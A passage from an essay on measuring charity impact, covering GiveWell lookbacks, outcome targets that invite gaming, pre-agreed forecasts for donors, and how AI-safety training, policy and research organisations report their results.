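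The third case is Results for Development's amoxicillin work in Tanzania, where Salisbury saw the slower rise in stocks of untargeted medicines as some evidence of an effect. The data in GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on these grants, which total about $13 million, support that only in part. Surveyors did not start tracking most of the comparison medicines until May 2020, and this is what happened after that:

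| Share of facilities with the medicine in stock | May 2020 | March 2022 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amoxicillin tablets (targeted) | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | +37 |
| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | +14 |
| Benzylpenicillin injection | 84% | 90% | +6 |
| Zinc and rehydration salts, packed together | 69% | 59% | −10 |

Two of the four untargeted medicines gained more than amoxicillin. Results for Development considers the zinc packs a suitable comparison because they lost outside funding in 2016, when the same UNICEF contract expired. They also make the grant look better than the other comparisons do, and GiveWell admits that it should have chosen a comparison in advance. Most of the rise in amoxicillin availability, from 48% in March 2017, came before May 2020, while Results for Development was buying the drug with GiveWell's money. Those purchases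 probably put more amoxicillin on the shelves, but the data are much less informative about whether the later advice did. GiveWell's best guess is that the grants were nine times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a range from two to thirteen.

### When an outcome count becomes a target

Hassenfeld said the errors in the dispenser data were not fraud, but people at Evidence Action had reasons to hope for a high usage figure. GiveWell's decision on renewal would depend heavily on how many people used the dispensers, and GiveWell had expected the programme to bring in about a third of the charity's revenue. Surveyors also had a daily quota of households, and Crossett thought this pressure made them more likely to end up with the nearest or keenest ones.

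Evidence Action is considering paying promoters, who have been volunteers. That could well increase chlorination. But if their pay depended on measured use and they still supplied the list of households to test, they would gain by leaving out neighbours who never use the dispenser. Similar risks arise wherever payments depend on a count, as New Incentives' payments to caregivers do. Cohen mentioned fraud and double enrolment among the things staff can ask about in a lookback.

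Accurate counting would not solve the whole problem, because an organisation can also improve its figures by changing whom it serves. Suppose a funder starts basing its payments to the invented job-training charity for the long-term unemployed on that charity's placement rate. The charity could raise the rate from 35% to 60% by recruiting the other charity's more employable trainees, but its impact would fall by half, even though every job it reported was real.

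The 13-week employment check that the Congressional Budget Office praised in federal job training can be gamed in the same way, and it misses jobs lost after the 13 weeks. To reward impact, a funder would have to estimate how many of each kind of trainee would have found work without the course, and follow the trainees long enough to see whether the difference lasts.

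## Applying the test to AI-safety organisations

AI-safety organisations try to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help. Most do research, train people or try to influence policy, and each kind of work has its own chain from outputs to outcomes.

| | Research | Policy | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Papers, tests, datasets | Briefings, recommendations | People who finish a course or fellowship |
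| Earlier intermediate outcome | AI developers adopt the method | Lawmakers put the text into law | Alumni take jobs in AI safety |
| Later intermediate outcome | Models behave more safely | Companies change what they do | People do useful work that they would not otherwise have done |
| Final outcome | A catastrophe avoided | A catastrophe avoided | A catastrophe avoided |

Outsiders can trace research as far as adoption if a developer names the method in its published safety documents. They will find it harder to tell whether the method made the model safer, since tests cover only some situations and the developer will have changed other things too. Bills are public, so a policy group can sometimes point to its own wording in one. But much of what companies do next happens in private, and a company that follows the new rule may have planned to do so anyway. For training programmes, the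 last step outsiders can see is usually the participant getting a job, and nobody can look up whether that would have happened without the programme.

Nobody can count any global catastrophes that AI-safety organisations prevent. GiveWell can't identify the children whom nets saved either, but it can compare children born before and after a net campaign. Evaluators can't do the same for a global catastrophe because they have no other world to compare with ours.

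An example from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an idea of how little the passing years would reveal. GovAI is a London organisation that researches AI policy and trains people to work on it. One of its researchers, Luca Righetti, estimated that if AI made many more science graduates capable of a biological attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Suppose that a new law prevented the whole of that rise. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be

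with the law: 0.9985¹⁰ ≈ 98.5%

without the law: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%.

Ten years without a catastrophe are likely whether or not the law works, so they are almost no evidence that it did. Yet Righetti estimates that a working law would reduce expected deaths by about 12,000 a year, far more than most charities could hope to prevent.

Several groups may also have a fair claim to the same success. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an AI-testing organisation. He told MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, that Apollo would not exist without it. But Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Hobbhahn had already started doing safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. If the fellowship and the grant were both necessary, MATS and the fund can each truthfully claim full credit for Apollo,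 and a donor who adds up their claims will count it twice. Crediting policy groups is also difficult because the government may already have wanted to do what they advised, a problem GiveWell faced with its advisory grant in Tanzania.

People also disagree about which changes are good. Ryan Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, notes that safety researchers still argue about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, has helped or harmed. Even measurement is controversial. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the length of the tasks these models can complete had doubled about every seven months. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia citing the trend in January 2026, and argues that METR's graph of it has probably brought more money into AI. The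 quotation doesn't show that Sequoia invested more because of the graph, so the essay's claim of harm is as hard to prove as a claim of benefit by METR would be.

### Do donors check?

Jack Lewars, who founded the donor advisory Ultra Philanthropy, argued in 2026 that most donors in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available) never find out whether their grants worked. They estimate the impact beforehand but don't revisit the estimate. Lewars thinks AI governance would gain most from better monitoring. Monitoring is usually strictest for bed nets, where uncertainty is lowest, and often absent for policy work, where uncertainty is highest.

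Lewars describes a grantee that told a donor it had made 20 policy recommendations. The donor had not asked how many were implemented. When somebody pressed the grantee, it said that governments had implemented only four, even in part. That could be a good result if the four were important and would not have been implemented anyway.

Lewars also cites a survey in which Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, questioned 22 major donors who take well-paid jobs in order to give. Thirteen, including four of the six who worked at frontier AI companies, could not tell whether AI-governance work achieves anything. The survey is small, and it measures what donors know rather than what the grants did. Some of the 13 may be right that nobody can tell yet. Lewars puts more of the blame on donors for not asking the right questions at the right time.

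Ultra Philanthropy sells help with asking these questions, and Lewars recommends that donors who give over $1 million a year hire an evaluation consultant or an advisory firm with evaluation expertise. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the sweeping claims about the field, which rest largely on Lewars's own experience with grantees. It matters less for the procedure, which a donor can try without hiring anyone.

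Grantees' first objection is that monitoring takes too much time. Lewars thinks a monitoring plan should take a project about half a day. Someone who has done this work inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer for a single funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own measures. Lewars answered that funders should share indicators, and that grantees could report on a simple plan in under ten minutes. Both may be right, because scoring a few yes-or-no forecasts is much quicker than agreeing on them.

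Claiming credit in public can also ruin the relationships a group depends on, as Future Matters points out. A legislator, for example, might not want it reported that a think tank wrote their bill. The group can tell its donors in confidence, but then nobody else can check the claim.

A proxy can mislead even when it is accurate. Lewars recalls an organisation reporting that someone it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI-safety decision for the US National Security Council. By most measures of policy influence, the placement would have been a major success, but about a week before the organisation's report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended.

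### Forecasts agreed before the grant

Under Lewars's procedure, the donor and grantee agree on a few written indicators before the donor gives any money. The grantee estimates how likely it is to meet each one, and every year the two compare those estimates with what happened, including any indicators the grantee missed. For example, a hypothetical policy group that wants AI developers to report serious accidents might agree with its donor on three events that could happen within a year.

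| Indicator | Group's forecast | Result after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state legislature passes a bill that requires accident reports | 50% | Yes |
| A national regulator's draft guidance includes the group's definition of a serious accident | 30% | No |
| At least one of five named developers starts publishing its accidents | 20% | No |

The expected number of successes is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, and the group had one. A donor can also score each forecast by its squared error, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average here is

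(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13.

Zero is perfect, and anyone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25.

One year of this is weak evidence about the group's judgement. If the three events are independent and the forecasts are exactly right, the chance of no successes is still 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 28%. A donor with ten such grantees learns more, because they would have 30 forecasts and should expect about ten successes. Only three successes would suggest that the grantees were overconfident, unless a single event such as a lost election made many of the plans fail.

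Attaching a probability to each milestone discourages fundraisers from promising milestones that their own colleagues think unlikely. It also shows when a group has chosen only easy targets, and Lewars looks harder at a plan that gives every indicator a 95% chance of being met. Hitting every target is therefore not good in itself, and an ambitious plan that falls short may be more useful to the donor.

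The procedure measures progress and calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match what happens, but not whether the group caused the successes. Suppose the chances without the group would have been 40%, 25% and 15%. On average, 0.8 successes would then have happened anyway, so the group's expected contribution is 0.2, though its record still shows one success. The 0.8 is a guess that no later event can confirm, and only the 1.0 is written down in advance and scored.

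A real plan that Ultra Philanthropy agreed with a climate advocacy group in 2025 has this weakness. It includes a forecast of a 65% chance that Congress would pass a bipartisan bill on permits for building projects. If the bill passes, the donor still won't know whether the group made any difference. Lewars's other suggestions, such as looking for a group's own language in a bill or phoning congressional staff to ask who influenced them, give better evidence of the group's influence. Lewars accepts that neither can establish that the law reduced any risk.

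### What training programmes report

Training programmes publish more figures than most AI-safety organisations. The table includes two fellowships, a provider of free online courses, and AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into short team projects with a mentor. The figures for the camp come from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned.

| Programme | Outputs | Intermediate outcomes | Counterfactual |
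| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI | 81 three-month fellows in 2025 | About 60% of alumni in longer-term AI-governance roles after a year | None given |
| MATS | Over 500 researchers trained, over 200 papers | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security, 10% co-founded a start-up in the field | Alumni's own opinion, in a 2024 survey |
| BlueDot Impact | Over 10,000 people trained | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | Staff judgement, for a 2022 course |
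| AI Safety Camp | Team projects | 5–10% of participants plausibly become researchers | Outside estimate from a survey and tracking |

Strong applicants would raise all of these percentages without any help, just as they would raise the job-training charity's placement rate. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for every fellow. People who win a place against that competition probably have other ways into the field.

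BlueDot Impact made the most explicit attempt at a counterfactual. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of the 342 people admitted to the course were already working on AI safety. Two years later, staff used a survey and online profiles and found 123 working in the field. Of the additional 105, 85 had already wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had shown no such interest when they applied, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be working on AI safety today without the course.

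At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is about £1,200 for each alumnus in AI safety, or £7,500 for each of the 20 BlueDot may have brought into the field, if it is right about all of them. Both costs look low. The second figure leaves out any help the course gave the other 85, which could be considerable. But ChatGPT appeared during those two years and interest in AI safety rose everywhere, so some of the 20 might have entered it anyway. The careers of the 108 applicants BlueDot turned down would have made a useful comparison.

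BlueDot Impact's *About us* page now reports $71 million raised and $12.6 million given out in grants, which are inputs and outputs. The 25% figure is harder to interpret than the older ones because BlueDot publishes no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. This criticism comes from *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. She found that none had published a comparison group or chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

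MATS was one of the more open programmes. Its 2024 survey, which Richards summarised, reached 72 alumni, or 46% of those from the first four cohorts, and 78% of respondents were working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). If none of the roughly 85 people who did not reply were working on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. It is probably closer to 90% than to 36%, but successful alumni are more likely to reply, a bias flagged in an analysis of a 2025 MATS survey.

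MATS used the same survey to ask alumni about the counterfactual, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is weak evidence that the programme made the difference. Thomas-Walters also noted that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that most people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, though being willing to work unpaid would not have given them a mentor.

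Kidd replied that the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into the field quickly, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. Saving someone a year is a real benefit, but the 80% figure does not show that MATS does this, and the survey gives only modest support. In the survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

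In a 2023 survey of 329 people by Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and BlueDot, 60% named a programme or organisation that it funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. Asya takes this as a sign that such programmes reliably change careers. But the survey covered people already doing this work or likely to do it, so it missed everyone who attended a university group and then did something else. It can show that programmes are common in successful careers, but not how often a programme leads to one.

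Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who narrowly missed. Many programmes score their applicants, and people just above and below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so the programme would account for most of any later difference between them. An evaluator could look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, without relying on a survey. Single cohorts are too small, so programmes would have to pool their data.

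The best objection came from someone who has worked with ML4Good, which runs short AI-safety courses. They expect the top three participants to matter more than the other twelve combined, and a comparison at the threshold leaves out those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the course. Both points seem right, so the study would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places but not whether the programme should exist.

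It would also not show whether the employer would have hired somebody equally good anyway. If so, the programme has changed who holds the job without adding anyone to the field. Thomas-Walters found no programme in the audit that had published anything on this, and suggests asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

The audit also found that the best-funded programmes tended to disclose least. AI Safety Camp, with a budget of at most $300,000 a year, was the only one to publish a full outside assessment. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, so it was not fully independent. Kidd suggested that the camp had commissioned the assessment because fundraising was going badly. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. Other donors can't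 learn from unpublished studies, however good they are. ML4Good published its own assessment after reading the audit, and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Papers, citations and influence

Research groups have fewer outcomes to count, so they tend to report what they made and who noticed it. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes the tools the group launched and names its most visited page. METR tells potential donors about the studies that past donations have funded. Elsewhere, METR lists pilot risk assessments with five AI companies and technical help for the European AI Office. These are closer to intermediate outcomes because other institutions have used METR's expertise.

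Some claims of influence are much easier to check than others. GovAI names a staff member who helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a public document, as a vice-chair. Australia's Gradient Institute reports 45 education sessions, which are an output, and says that it "shaped" 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. Shaping a guide could mean writing it or commenting on a draft. In these claims, neither organisation accounts for what would have happened anyway, and a different vice-chair might have produced much the same code.

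A paper is an output, while a citation is weak evidence of an intermediate outcome. It shows that another researcher has noticed the work, but that researcher may be citing it to argue that the method is useless. Citation totals also rise over time because old papers go on collecting citations, even if a programme gets worse. In successive recruitment notices, MATS reported more than 115 papers and 5,200 citations, then 150 and 7,400, and most recently 200 and 12,300. From the first notice to the latest, papers rose by about 74% and citations by about 137%, and much of the increase in citations may have come from old papers.

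AI has made paper and citation counts less informative by making papers easier to produce. More papers mean more reference lists, so citations can rise without anyone's work becoming more useful. Comparing a paper's citations with those of other papers from the same field and month would correct for some of this.

Adoption is a better measure, and Lewars's procedure suits it. Before a grant, a research group could name three methods it expects developers to use within two years and put a probability on each. The donor could then look for those methods in the developers' safety documents.
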